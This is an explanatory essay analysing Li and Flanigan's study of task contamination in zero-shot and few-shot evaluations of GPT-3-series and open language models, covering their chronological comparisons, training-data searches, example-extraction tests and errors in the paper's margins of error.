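# Task contamination and the few-shot evaluation of language models: Li and Flanigan's study

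## What zero-shot and few-shot scores assume, and what task contamination is

Task contamination is the presence of a task's training examples, inputs together with their answers, in the data that a language model learned from. Researchers often report "zero-shot" scores, where the model is supposed to have had no examples of the task, or "few-shot" scores, where it is supposed to have had only a handful. They read a good score as a sign of general ability. Contamination undermines this kind of test because a model whose training data contained hundreds of examples was not working from none or a handful, though its answers may still be right.

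In *Task Contamination: Language Models May Not Be Few-Shot Anymore*, Li and Flanigan (2024) of the University of California, Santa Cruz, argued that task contamination affected many evaluations of the leading models of the day. They released the paper in December 2023, and AAAI, a large conference on artificial intelligence, published it in March 2024. They tested twelve models, five of them from OpenAI's GPT-3 series, on sixteen classification datasets and one dataset for writing database queries. They looked for contamination with four methods, ranging from comparing scores on older and newer datasets to searching training data for task examples.

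### From text prediction to a test score

Developers first pretrain a language model, which means training a neural network to predict what comes next in a huge body of text, much of it from the web. The finished model continues whatever text a user supplies, called the prompt. To get a task done, the user writes a prompt whose natural continuation is the answer.

A zero-shot prompt gives a model an instruction with no examples. Li and Flanigan's appendix includes one for SST-2, a 2013 dataset of sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. The prompt reads "Classify the sentiment: it 's a charming and often affecting journey", and the expected output is the single word "Positive". The prompt does not list the permitted answers, so the model has to come up with the labels as well as judge the sentiment. A few-shot prompt puts several sentences with their correct labels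 before the new one. The examples don't change the model's parameters (the numbers fixed in training), so any gain comes from processing them as part of the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning.

Many models also go through instruction tuning, in which developers train the pretrained model further on instructions paired with good responses. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote more than 60 existing datasets as instructions and trained a 137-billion-parameter model on them. Its zero-shot scores rose substantially on most of the types of task they had held out of training. Because instruction tuning uses labelled task examples, it is also an obvious way to introduce task contamination, and the risk depends heavily on which tasks developers hold out.

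A score should be compared with the majority baseline, which is the accuracy obtained by always giving the dataset's most frequent label. This baseline is 50.9% for SST-2, because its two labels are nearly balanced, and 72.8% for CREPE, a dataset about questions that rest on false assumptions. An accuracy of 70% is therefore well above the baseline on SST-2 but below it on CREPE.

### What GPT-3 seemed to show

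Before 2020, the usual way to apply a language model to a task was to fine-tune it, which means training it further on thousands or even hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of that task. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, skipped this step. They gave GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, as many solved examples as the prompt could hold, typically 10 to 100. On some datasets this was enough to match fine-tuned models. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The last score was a record for models that answer without looking anything up, including fine-tuned ones. Larger models often benefited more from examples, which Brown and colleagues took as a possible sign that they are better at learning from a prompt.

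Few-shot scores mattered because they suggested that a single model could pick up a new task from a few examples, roughly as people do, a comparison that Brown and colleagues made. Li and Flanigan describe what followed as an "explosion of work" on in-context learning.

In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues list this doubt among the limitations. They say it is ambiguous whether few-shot learning teaches the model a new task "from scratch" or the model simply recognises a task it learned in training. They describe a spectrum. At one end, the training set contains examples just like those in the test. Further along, the model recognises the same task in another format, or adapts to a particular style of a general task such as question answering. At the far end, it learns a wholly new skill. They thought that unscrambling words probably belonged near the far end, while translation "clearly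 must be learned during pretraining". A footnote adds that the terms zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot are meant to be neutral on this question. So anyone who takes a zero-shot score to come from a model that had seen no examples of the task is assuming something Brown and colleagues never claimed.

Later experiments found evidence of both task recognition and task learning. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated the two by changing the labels in few-shot prompts for 16 classification datasets. With random labels, the examples show what kind of task it is but not which answer goes with which input. Even the smallest GPT-3 model still scored about 10 points above chance with eight such examples, and larger models did no better. In a second condition, they replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, so the model had to learn the pairing from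 the prompt. Accuracy in this condition rose with model size and the number of examples.

This shows that large models can learn a new pairing of labels, but not that they learn the underlying distinction. A model may already separate good reviews from bad ones and need only learn that good is now "1". Pan and colleagues make a similar concession when they write that such learning may be an advanced form of task recognition. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that the two abilities compete during pretraining. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) still uses the distinction between these abilities, and proposes tests to tell whether a demonstration merely selects a familiar routine or establishes a new rule.

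### Li and Flanigan's definition

In a footnote, Li and Flanigan define zero-shot evaluation as one "where a model has seen zero examples for the task". If the model has seen a small number N of examples, they call the evaluation N-shot, or few-shot. (They set aside an older usage, in which zero-shot meant predicting classes that were absent from training.) In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues count the examples in the prompt, whereas Li and Flanigan count every example the model has ever seen. If a model's pretraining data included 5,000 labelled film reviews and its prompt includes none, the test is zero-shot by the GPT-3 paper's count and 5,000-shot by Li and Flanigan's.

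Li and Flanigan define task contamination as "the inclusion of task training examples in the pre-training data". Including these examples makes the evaluation "no longer zero or few-shot". Their definition covers only pretraining, but they also searched the instruction-tuning data of two models, so in practice they apply the term to any stage of training.

Test data contamination is "the inclusion of test data examples and labels" in the training data, which lets a model score well by recalling answers. With task contamination alone, the model has seen examples of the task but not the test items. Deleting every test item from the training data therefore removes test data contamination but not task contamination. Most research has dealt with leaked test data, and that problem persists. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) reports signs of contamination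 for 67.9% of model-language pairs on PAWS-X, an older multilingual dataset, across seven models.

Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, use a thought experiment to illustrate how task exposure might matter. Suppose one model has seen 3 problems in the style of GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school maths, and another has seen 10,000. The first may still need step-by-step reasoning to solve its next problem, while the second might only have to complete a familiar pattern, which they compare to muscle memory. The example points to a gap in the definition, because exposure comes in degrees and Li and Flanigan do not say how large N can be and still count as "few".

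### Earlier finds

Two groups had already found task examples in training data. Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Prompting Language Models for Linguistic Structure*, studied part-of-speech tagging, the task of marking each word as a noun, a verb and so on. They searched the Pile, the public text collection used to train the model GPT-NeoX, and found hand-tagged data in the field's standard format, with up to 33,000 entries for a single tag. The Pile includes material from GitHub, a code-sharing site where the tagged files are kept. They found no trace of their own test set, so this was task contamination without test data contamination.

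To estimate the effect, Blevins and colleagues replaced the official tags with plain English names, such as "adjective", which they assumed had not appeared as tags in the model's training data. Accuracy fell from 83.55% to 78.11%, and they took the 5.4-point drop as the likely benefit of training on the tagged files. The estimate is rough because changing the labels can make a prompt easier or harder for other reasons. The same change made no clear difference in a second task, finding the names of people, places and organisations.

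Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, studied translation in PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Although nobody had deliberately put translation examples into PaLM's training data, the researchers found over 30 million pairs of translated sentences in it, covering English and 44 other languages. They concluded that none of these languages was "truly zero-shot" for translation. They also trained smaller models without the pairs. At 1 billion parameters, zero-shot translation into English from widely used languages got worse by 7.4 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. At 8 billion parameters, the drop was 2 or 3 points in several conditions.

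Li and Flanigan credit both groups with noticing the problem and say that neither analysed it systematically. That is fair as a criticism of breadth, but within a single body of training data, both groups counted cases more thoroughly than anyone can for a model such as GPT-3, whose training data is not public.

### Hard cases

If a model's training data includes labelled sentences from the SST-2 training set, its zero-shot score on SST-2 is contaminated under any reading of the definition.

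Li and Flanigan specify in a footnote that an input in the training data counts as task contamination only if its answer appears with it. For GPT-3, an automatic search flagged more than 90% of the examples in three reading-comprehension datasets as possibly contaminated, but in every overlap that Brown and colleagues inspected, the training data contained the source passage without the questions and answers. *Multilingual Definition Modeling* (2025) makes the same distinction for writing dictionary definitions, counting pairs of words and definitions as contamination but not words merely used in context.

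A description of the task without examples does not count as task contamination either. When Li and Flanigan searched training data, they left out passages that only describe a task. This fits the ordinary meaning of zero-shot, which allows an instruction in the prompt. In practice, though, descriptions and examples can be hard to separate. Blevins and colleagues found a line in the Pile explaining that the tag DET means determiner, "e.g. a, an, the", which describes the tag but also pairs three words with their correct tag.

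Star ratings are the most awkward case. Film reviews on the web often carry them, and most of those reviews were never part of SST-2. They are therefore not training examples for SST-2 itself, but if the task is telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, a review with a five-star rating is an input paired with its answer. Li and Flanigan lean towards this broader definition when they write that "any examples demonstrating the task" indicate possible contamination, whether or not they match the dataset. But they never say where one task stops and another begins. The translation pairs in PaLM's data raise the same question, as do trivia lists on the web. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) describes web pages of trivia questions and answers as "precisely supervised training data" for answering questions from memory.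 On that view, GPT-3's TriviaQA results were probably not few-shot.

It is hard to decide where one task ends and another begins. Sanh and colleagues define a task as a general ability that a group of datasets tests, and admit that the categories are "fuzzy". Wei and colleagues note that some earlier work called a task unseen as long as the same dataset was absent from training. They use a stricter rule, grouping datasets into clusters by type and counting a dataset as unseen only if its whole cluster was left out of instruction tuning. They also concede that drawing the clusters is partly subjective. There is no natural limit to how broad a cluster can be. Almost any exercise can be phrased as a question with an answer, and if question answering counts as one task, no model trained on web text could be tested on it zero-shot.

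The choice changes what Li and Flanigan's finding means. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, restates it as exposure to "task-related samples", which could include the star ratings and perhaps the unlabelled sentences. Li and Flanigan themselves define tasks more broadly in some places than in others. When they searched training data, they used one pattern, the word "entailment", for four datasets about whether one text follows from another. When they asked models to produce training examples, they named most datasets individually or described them closely, but for SST-2 they asked only for examples of a "sentiment analysis task".

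## Comparing datasets released before and after a model's training data was collected

Outsiders cannot search GPT-3's training data for task examples, so Li and Flanigan first compared models' scores on datasets released before and after their training data was collected, a method they call chronological analysis. Training data gathered in 2019 could contain a dataset from 2013 but not one released in 2023. If a model does well on old datasets and badly on new ones of similar difficulty, it may have trained on examples of the old tasks. Li and Flanigan rate the method high in recall and low in precision, meaning that it will probably catch contamination that raised a score, but other causes can produce the same pattern.

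### Models, datasets and wins

Five of the twelve models belong to the GPT-3 series: the original davinci, three successors (davinci-001, -002 and -003) and GPT-3.5-turbo. The other seven are open models, which anyone can download, and have about 6 to 7 billion parameters each. Two of these, Alpaca and Vicuna, are versions of LLaMA that their developers trained further on output from OpenAI's models. The original GPT-3 was far larger, so any comparison between the two groups also compares models of different sizes.

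Nine of the sixteen classification datasets date from 2009 to 2019 and come from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two standard collections of language tests. The seven newer ones date from 2021 to 2023:

- StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that take several unstated steps to answer.
- Two versions of NewsMTSC ask about the sentiment of a news sentence towards someone named in it.
- NLI4Wills is about the validity of statements in legal wills.
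- CREPE is about false assumptions in questions.
- FOMC asks whether a sentence from the US central bank leans towards tighter or looser monetary policy.
- NewsMet is about metaphors in headlines.

Twelve models and sixteen datasets make 192 pairs. In 136 of them the dataset is pre-collection, meaning it was released before that model's training data was collected, and in the other 56 it is post-collection. The classification is slightly imprecise because the paper gives release dates only by year, so the three datasets from 2019 count as pre-collection even for Fairseq MoE, whose training data ends in February 2019.

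For each pair, Li and Flanigan checked whether the model beat the majority baseline. They counted wins instead of averaging accuracies so that a few datasets with very large differences would not dominate. But this method counts a win by half a point as much as a win by thirty, so they also repeated the comparison counting only wins that were statistically significant at the 99% level. They plotted the resulting shares without printing the numbers, so the counts below come from their tables of scores. A tie does not count as a win.

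| Model | Training data up to | Zero-shot wins, pre-collection | Zero-shot wins, post-collection | Few-shot wins, pre-collection | Few-shot wins, post-collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | Oct 2019 | 1 of 9 | 0 of 7 | 4 of 9 | 0 of 7 |
| davinci-001 | Oct 2019 | 5 of 9 | 3 of 7 | 8 of 9 | 3 of 7 |
| davinci-002 | Jun 2021 | 8 of 12 | 2 of 4 | 12 of 12 | 2 of 4 |
| davinci-003 | Jun 2021 | 12 of 12 | 1 of 4 | 12 of 12 | 1 of 4 |
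| GPT-3.5-turbo | Sep 2021 | 12 of 12 | 1 of 4 | 12 of 12 | 2 of 4 |
| Fairseq MoE | Feb 2019 | 4 of 9 | 0 of 7 | 2 of 9 | 0 of 7 |
| GPT-J | 2020 | 3 of 9 | 0 of 7 | 4 of 9 | 0 of 7 |
| OPT | Oct 2021 | 3 of 12 | 0 of 4 | 5 of 12 | 1 of 4 |
| BLOOM | before Aug 2022 | 2 of 13 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 13 | 0 of 3 |
| LLaMA | Aug 2022 | 6 of 13 | 0 of 3 | 9 of 13 | 1 of 3 |
| Alpaca | as LLaMA, plus davinci-003 output | 5 of 13 | 0 of 3 | 9 of 13 | 1 of 3 |
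| Vicuna | as LLaMA, plus ChatGPT output | 6 of 13 | 0 of 3 | 11 of 13 | 1 of 3 |
| All | | 67 of 136 (49%) | 7 of 56 (13%) | 91 of 136 (67%) | 12 of 56 (21%) |

Li and Flanigan compared the two groups of pairs with a Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than in the other. The difference was significant at the 99% level in both the zero-shot and few-shot settings, including when they counted only significant wins. A paired sign test, which compares the two shares model by model, was significant at the 95% level. All twelve models won on a larger share of their pre-collection datasets than of their post-collection ones in both settings.

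These tests wrongly treat the pairs or the models as independent. The 192 pairs reuse the same sixteen datasets, three of the models share LLaMA's pretraining, and both versions of NewsMTSC come from one paper. If CREPE is unusually difficult, for example, it adds twelve losses. A stricter check counts, for each dataset, how many models beat its baseline zero-shot. That count ranges from 3 to 10 for the nine older datasets and from 0 to 4 for the seven newer ones. A Mann-Whitney test on these sixteen counts is still significant at the 99% level, so the gap between old and new datasets does not depend on counting the same datasets repeatedly.

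Two datasets show how large the gap can be. RTE, from 2009, asks whether one short text follows from another. NLI4Wills, from 2022, supplies a law, a condition and a statement from a will, and asks whether the law and condition support the statement, refute it or have no bearing on it. Zero-shot accuracy across the GPT-3 series was as follows:

| Dataset | Majority baseline | davinci | davinci-001 | davinci-002 | davinci-003 | GPT-3.5-turbo |
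|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 52.7 | 29.6 | 57.4 | 75.1 | 83.8 | 72.6 |
| NLI4Wills | 55.7 | 17.6 | 23.1 | 15.7 | 33.7 | 41.6 |

On RTE the later models score 20 to 31 points above the baseline, while none of the five reaches the baseline on NLI4Wills. One would expect this if the later models had trained on examples of RTE. But a random choice among three labels would be right a third of the time, and davinci-002 scored less than half of that on NLI4Wills. Lack of exposure alone would not push a model so far below chance, so davinci-002 must have favoured a wrong label or often failed to give one of the three answers.

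To attribute the gap to contamination, Li and Flanigan also need to show that the newer datasets are no harder, that the dates are reliable, and that other differences between the models do not explain the pattern.

### Whether the newer datasets are harder

Li and Flanigan recognised that newer datasets might be harder. They excluded tasks known to be difficult for language models, such as the maths problems in GSM8K, and used the accuracy of fine-tuned models to measure the difficulty of the rest. This accuracy had almost no relation to release year (R² = 0.001, where 0 means no fit and 1 a perfect fit).

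The fine-tuning check rules out only the difficulty that remains once a model has learned the labels and the answer format. A zero-shot model has to work these out from the prompt. Eight of the nine older datasets have two labels, whereas four of the seven newer ones have three. On a balanced two-label dataset, a model that guesses scores close to the majority baseline and will sometimes beat it by luck. On a three-label dataset, it scores about 33%, well below the majority baselines, which range from 40% to 56% here. Fine-tuning largely removes this disadvantage, so fine-tuned accuracy would not reveal it.

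The number of labels cannot be the whole explanation, because the three newer datasets with two labels also gave few zero-shot wins, 5 in 36 attempts. The answer format matters too. LLaMA scored 2.2% zero-shot on one version of NewsMTSC and 48.3% with a few examples in the prompt, so the first score can hardly measure how well it classifies sentiment.

NLI4Wills has also been hard for more recent models. In *Breaking Bureaucracy*, Baratov, van Stein and Verberne (2026) tested open models from 2026 on a Tennessee set of 255 items, the same number that Li and Flanigan used. The best, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen-3.6, scored lower zero-shot than an older, much smaller model fine-tuned on the task. The dataset had been public for about four years by then, so the low scores on it in 2023 probably reflect the difficulty of the task as well as its novelty.

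Li and Flanigan's second argument against difficulty as the explanation is that the same gap appears for models with collection dates from 2019 to 2022. They conclude that a dataset's age relative to the model matters more than its absolute age. Their design tests this claim only weakly, because only the four datasets from 2021 and 2022 are pre-collection for some models and post-collection for others. The nine older datasets are pre-collection for every model, and the three from 2023 are post-collection for every model.

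The three datasets from 2021 are the most useful here because they were released after the training data for the four earliest models was collected, but before the data for the other eight was. In few-shot tests on these datasets, the earlier four models won in 2 of 12 attempts and the later eight in 16 of 24. The later models also did better on the datasets from 2023, winning in 9 of 24 attempts against 1 of 12, even though every model's training data was collected before 2023. Part of their advantage on the 2021 datasets must therefore come from something other than when the datasets were released. The rest is compatible with contamination, but the evidence comes from only three datasets.

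### Whether the dates can be trusted

A collection date can be a poor guide to which datasets a model has seen. The model may have seen a dataset released after that date, or its training data may contain little from the months just before it.

FOMC was released in 2023, after the training data for every GPT-3 model had been collected, yet davinci-002 scored 61.5% on it zero-shot against a baseline of 49.4%. FOMC's creators had tested GPT-3 models on it before its release, and Li and Flanigan suggest that OpenAI may have used the data from those tests to update its models, though they offer no direct evidence of this. FOMC accounts for four of the seven zero-shot wins on post-collection datasets, so this explanation would remove most of the exceptions to their pattern. But if low scores on new datasets count as evidence that the old ones were contaminated, and high scores on a new dataset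 count as evidence of a leak, almost no result could count against the hypothesis. Avoiding this problem requires evidence of a leak that does not depend on the score.

The second problem is common. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) distinguished a model's reported cutoff from its effective cutoff for a particular resource, which is the date of the version the model matches best. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 much-edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured which month's text each model predicted most easily. GPT-J matched March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in its training data. LLaMA matched a version from between 2017 and 2020, although its training data included Wikipedia from the summer of 2022. Cheng and colleagues found that such mismatches arise because new web crawls contain a great deal of old text and because deduplication software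 misses many near-copies.

The training data described in *LLaMA* (2023) fits this finding. Web crawls from 2017 to 2020 make up 67% of the data, and Wikipedia copies from June to August 2022 make up 4.5%. The August 2022 collection date in Li and Flanigan's table therefore applies to only a small part of the data. They count four datasets from 2021 and 2022 as released before LLaMA's data was collected, though the training data may contain little or nothing from them.

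This error does not favour the study's conclusion. LLaMA did not beat the baseline zero-shot on any of the four datasets, so moving them to the post-collection side would slightly widen the zero-shot gap and hardly change the few-shot gap. Training text from after a stated cutoff would also tend to hide contamination in this comparison, because it could raise scores on datasets counted as unseen.

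A single cutoff date is still a poor description of a newer model's training data. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events and looked for event dates after which the answers suddenly got worse. For Claude Sonnet 4 they found two such dates, February 2023 and December 2024, which may correspond to different stages of training. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B the date was September 2023, ten months before the declared cutoff.

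### Instruction tuning as a rival explanation

Later GPT-3 models also went through instruction tuning after pretraining, which could raise their zero-shot scores by teaching them to answer in the format a prompt specifies.

The first two models in the series, davinci and davinci-001, have the same collection date. Yet zero-shot accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, rose from 19.6% with davinci to 78.7% with davinci-001. Average accuracy across the nine older datasets rose from 27% to 61%. If the dates are right, new pretraining data cannot have caused these gains.

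Much of the rise seems to come from answering in the expected form. On SST-2, a film-review dataset with two labels, davinci scored 0.3% zero-shot and 91.7% few-shot. A model that could not tell good reviews from bad ones would not reach 91.7% after a few examples, so without them davinci was probably continuing the prompt with something other than a label. Examples in the prompt narrowed the gap between the two models on the older datasets from 34 points to 14. On BoolQ, davinci still trailed by 24 points, and some of that difference may reflect ability or exposure to similar questions.

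The newer datasets further support the rival explanation. All seven were released after the training data for both models was collected, and davinci-001 had a higher zero-shot score than davinci on each. The average rose from 19% to 46%. The changes OpenAI made between the two models therefore helped on datasets that could not have been in either model's pretraining data.

Li and Flanigan reject instruction tuning as the explanation because, from davinci-001 to the next model, davinci-002, scores rose on the older datasets but fell on the post-2021 datasets. They report that the fall was significant at the 95% level by a sign test. They infer that the tuning was specific to certain earlier datasets, since a general improvement in following instructions should have helped with both groups.

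Their own scores support this only in part:

| Dataset | Zero-shot, davinci-001 to davinci-002 | Few-shot, davinci-001 to davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 55.9 to 53.7 | 58.5 to 62.4 |
| NewsMTSC-MT | 48.8 to 34.8 | 43.2 to 61.0 |
| NewsMTSC-RW | 50.4 to 34.8 | 52.9 to 66.8 |
| NLI4Wills | 23.1 to 15.7 | 30.2 to 5.1 |
| CREPE | 40.1 to 28.1 | 44.9 to 73.8 |
| FOMC | 52.6 to 61.5 | 54.4 to 55.2 |
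| NewsMet | 50.9 to 57.0 | 51.3 to 49.5 |

Zero-shot accuracy fell on five of the seven datasets, but few-shot accuracy rose on five. Even the zero-shot result is far from significant at the 95% level when each dataset counts once, because a split at least as uneven as five to two would occur 45% of the time if rises and falls were equally likely. Li and Flanigan may have applied the sign test to individual test items instead, but they do not say whether they did.

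The changes in zero-shot scores also conflict with Li and Flanigan's argument. Scores fell on StrategyQA and the two versions of NewsMTSC, which came out in 2021 and count as pre-collection for davinci-002, so contamination should have raised those scores. The two datasets on which scores improved, FOMC and NewsMet, are post-collection.

Instruction tuning can explain why scores rise from one model to the next, but it less easily explains the pattern within davinci-003, which beat the baseline on all twelve datasets released before its training data was collected and on only one of the four released afterward. One possible explanation is that the tuning data resembled the older tasks. If it contained labelled examples of them, instruction tuning itself caused the contamination, and the two explanations do not conflict.

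### The printed margins of error

Anyone who compares individual scores in the paper should know that the margins printed beside them are too narrow. For an accuracy p on n test items, the usual margin is about 2.33 × √(p(1−p)/n) at the confidence level that Li and Flanigan seem to have used. Their printed values instead fit 2.33 × p(1−p)/√n, with a slightly larger multiplier for small datasets. The square root over p(1−p) is missing, as though they had used the variance where the formula calls for the standard deviation. Recomputing several zero-shot entries gives these margins:

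| Dataset and model | Test items | Accuracy | Printed margin | Recomputed margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI, davinci-001 | 71 | 43.7 | ±7.0 | about ±14 |
| RTE, davinci-001 | 277 | 57.4 | ±3.5 | about ±7 |
| NLI4Wills, GPT-3.5-turbo | 255 | 41.6 | ±3.6 | about ±7 |
| SST-2, davinci-001 | 872 | 58.0 | ±1.9 | about ±4 |
| COPA, davinci-003 | 100 | 93.0 | ±1.6 | about ±6 |

The printed margin of error is half as wide as it should be when accuracy is near 50%, and an even smaller fraction of the correct width when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. Davinci-001 clearly beats the RTE baseline of 52.7% if we use the printed margin, but may not if we use the recomputed one.

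The mistake does not seem to have affected the paper's significance tests. On FOMC, davinci-001 scored 54.4% few-shot against a baseline of 49.4%. That difference would be significant under the printed margin of 2.6 points, but Li and Flanigan do not count it as significant, which is consistent with the usual formula.

### Holding the kind of problem fixed

Most of the objections about difficulty arise because the older and newer datasets contain different tasks. In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) note that comparing separate datasets brings in many differences besides release date. They instead used two websites that had each published one kind of problem for many years. Codeforces hosts programming contests, and Project Euler sets mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing code. They tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo on problems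 from before and after September 2021, the stated training data cutoff of both models.

Besides looking for a drop in performance, they estimated how often each problem's name appeared on GitHub and included this figure in a regression with the problem's difficulty rating. If GPT-4 benefited from having seen solutions, problems that were common on GitHub should have been easier for it, but only if they were older than the cutoff. On Codeforces, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of GitHub presence raised the odds of passing a test case by 4.5% for the 6,738 older problems. The estimated effect was zero for the 1,378 newer ones. Greater difficulty among the newer problems would not alone explain why the link with GitHub disappeared.

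On Project Euler, neither model solved any problem from after the cutoff. This is a sharp drop from the earlier problems, but without any later successes, the effect of GitHub presence on those problems can't be estimated. Roberts and colleagues also concede that some unmeasured factor could have influenced both exposure and performance.

*Perish or Flourish?* (2026) made the same kind of comparison across four programming languages. GPT-4o's success rate in Java fell from 52.0% on problems released before its training cutoff to 32.8% on those released after it, and its rate in Scala fell from 35.8% to 21.6%. Its rates in OCaml and Haskell, which are rarer in training data, stayed low and stable. If the later problems were simply harder, scores should have fallen in all four languages, although low scores have less room to fall.

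These comparisons are better controlled than Li and Flanigan's, but they measure only the effect of exposure to particular problems. GPT-4's training data probably included many solved Codeforces problems, which would help it with new problems as well as old ones. By Li and Flanigan's definition, the test would therefore be contaminated both before and after the cutoff. A drop in score after the cutoff shows the advantage of training on the same problems, but any advantage from training on the task in general raises both scores and cancels out. Li and Flanigan had to change the task to look for this general advantage, so they could not hold difficulty fixed.

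## Looking for the examples themselves: training data, model output and exact matches

A researcher who finds labelled task examples in a model's training data does not need to compare old datasets with new ones. Li and Flanigan searched training data for such examples, asked models to produce training examples, and checked whether a model's answers matched a dataset word for word. They rate all three methods high in precision and low in recall, the reverse of the chronological analysis. A positive result should nearly always be right, but the methods will miss many contaminated models, for instance when the examples are stored in an unexpected format.

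The low recall is easy to confirm. The high precision holds for searching the training data but is doubtful for the other two methods, because a capable model can test positive on both without having seen the dataset.

### Searching the tuning data of Alpaca and Vicuna

Li and Flanigan searched only the instruction-tuning data of Alpaca and Vicuna, the two models built on LLaMA. Both sets were public and small enough to check by hand. For most datasets they wrote a search pattern, such as "hawkish" or "dovish" for FOMC and "classify the sentiment" for SST-2. They then inspected the matches and counted only those with both an input and its answer.

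Anything this check finds is a task example, so false alarms should be rare, but the check can miss examples. Four datasets had no usable pattern, and the search for SST-2 would miss a request worded as "Is this review favourable?" The pattern printed for MRPC, a dataset of paraphrases, is "[Pp]paraphrase", which has an extra p and so doesn't match the correctly spelled word. If Li and Flanigan ran the search as printed, their count of zero for MRPC is not evidence that its examples were absent.

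Li and Flanigan also compared each model's accuracy with LLaMA's, averaging the zero-shot and few-shot differences. The table shows the two differences separately for all six pairs with examples and for the three pairs without examples that had the largest gains.

| Model and dataset | Examples found | Zero-shot change | Few-shot change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, SST-2 | 8 | +29.5 | −0.4 | +14.6 |
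| Alpaca, NewsMet | 4 | +15.9 | −1.4 | +7.2 |
| Vicuna, RTE | 33 | −2.5 | +23.8 | +10.6 |
| Vicuna, WNLI | 33 | −2.8 | +18.3 | +7.7 |
| Vicuna, QNLI | 28 | +7.5 | +12.6 | +10.0 |
| Vicuna, FOMC | 1 | −10.7 | −0.2 | −5.4 |
| Alpaca, CREPE | 0 | +46.8 | +1.6 | +24.2 |
| Vicuna, StrategyQA | 0 | +17.1 | +3.5 | +10.3 |
| Alpaca, CB | 0 | +7.1 | +12.5 | +9.8 |

Alpaca's gain on CREPE was the largest, though no CREPE examples are known to be in its training data. The gain probably has little to do with skill at the task, because Alpaca's few-shot score only equals the majority baseline of 72.8% and its zero-shot score is lower.

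Overall, though, accuracy rose by an average of 7.5 points across the six pairs with at least one example and fell by 2.3 points across the 18 pairs where the search found none. SST-2 provides the strongest evidence that the examples helped. Alpaca improved there only in the zero-shot setting, while Vicuna, whose data yielded no SST-2 examples, improved by only 4.2 points zero-shot. LLaMA already scored 93.6% on SST-2 with examples in the prompt, so Alpaca's tuning probably taught it to answer with a label more than it taught it about sentiment. Both the eight SST-2 examples in Alpaca's tuning data and the rest of the instructions could have helped with that.

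The six pairs are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the counts for RTE, WNLI and QNLI all come from a single search for "entailment", and Li and Flanigan may have counted many of the same passages three times. Vicuna's loss on FOMC also breaks the pattern. In the AAAI version, Li and Flanigan report that performance improved on tasks with examples, but in the December 2023 version they limit the claim to tasks with more than one example, which excludes FOMC.

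### Asking models to produce training examples

Li and Flanigan also asked all twelve models to write training examples. For RTE, the prompt begins "Generate several training examples for Recognizing Textual Entailment dataset", then specifies that each example should have a premise and a hypothesis, and gives the two labels. If a model produced examples of the task, they took this as evidence of contamination. They adapted the idea from earlier work that looked for exact copies of test items, but did not require an exact match.

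The next table shows the results for the GPT-3 series and the two tuned open models, and each model's average zero-shot accuracy over the sixteen datasets. The averages are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Datasets with extracted examples | Of these, pre-collection | Average zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 0 of 16 | 0 of 9 | 23% |
| davinci-001 | 3 of 16 | 3 of 9 | 54% |
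| davinci-002 | 7 of 16 | 6 of 12 | 58% |
| davinci-003 | 13 of 16 | 11 of 12 | 66% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 13 of 16 | 11 of 12 | 69% |
| Alpaca | 0 of 16 | 0 of 13 | 46% |
| Vicuna | 4 of 16 | 4 of 13 | 41% |

In both versions of the paper, Li and Flanigan write that the GPT-3 models from davinci-001 onward can generate examples for all pre-collection datasets, but their table shows that davinci-001 succeeded on three of nine and that no model succeeded on StrategyQA.

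They also write that the number of extractable examples "closely tracks" the rise in zero-shot performance. Both rise, but not in proportion. From davinci to davinci-001, accuracy rose by 31 points and the number of datasets with extractable examples rose from zero to three. With the next model, that number more than doubled, but accuracy rose by only 4 points. Davinci also had no instruction tuning and could not follow the prompt, so its result of zero is not evidence about its training data. Li and Flanigan acknowledge this limitation for the five open models without instruction tuning.

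A more basic objection to the precision of this test is that a model may be able to write examples of a task it has never seen. Someone could invent a task today called KitchenFit, in which each item consists of a recipe and a list of kitchen equipment, and the label says whether a cook could make the dish with that equipment. No training examples would exist. Yet a capable model, given a prompt that names the inputs and the labels, could easily write several, such as a soufflé with no oven, labelled "infeasible", and a salad with a knife and a bowl, labelled "feasible". By Li and Flanigan's criterion, this would be evidence of contamination.

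Most of their prompts supply this kind of help. The prompt for WiC, a dataset about word meanings, asks for two sentences, a word that occurs in both, and the label true or false. Anyone who knows that "bank" has two meanings can write such an example. The MRPC prompt is more informative because it gives only the dataset's name, although that name includes the word "paraphrase". Davinci-003 and GPT-3.5-turbo produced examples for it, but the earlier models did not.

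The NewsMet results show the problem. The dataset came out in 2023, two years after the stated collection date of davinci-003's training data, and the prompt describes the examples as news headlines labelled as metaphorical or not. Davinci-003 produced examples but scored 50.2% on the dataset in both settings, 2 points below the majority baseline. The simpler explanation seems to be that the model made up the headlines, though the dataset could have leaked before its release, as Li and Flanigan suspect happened with FOMC.

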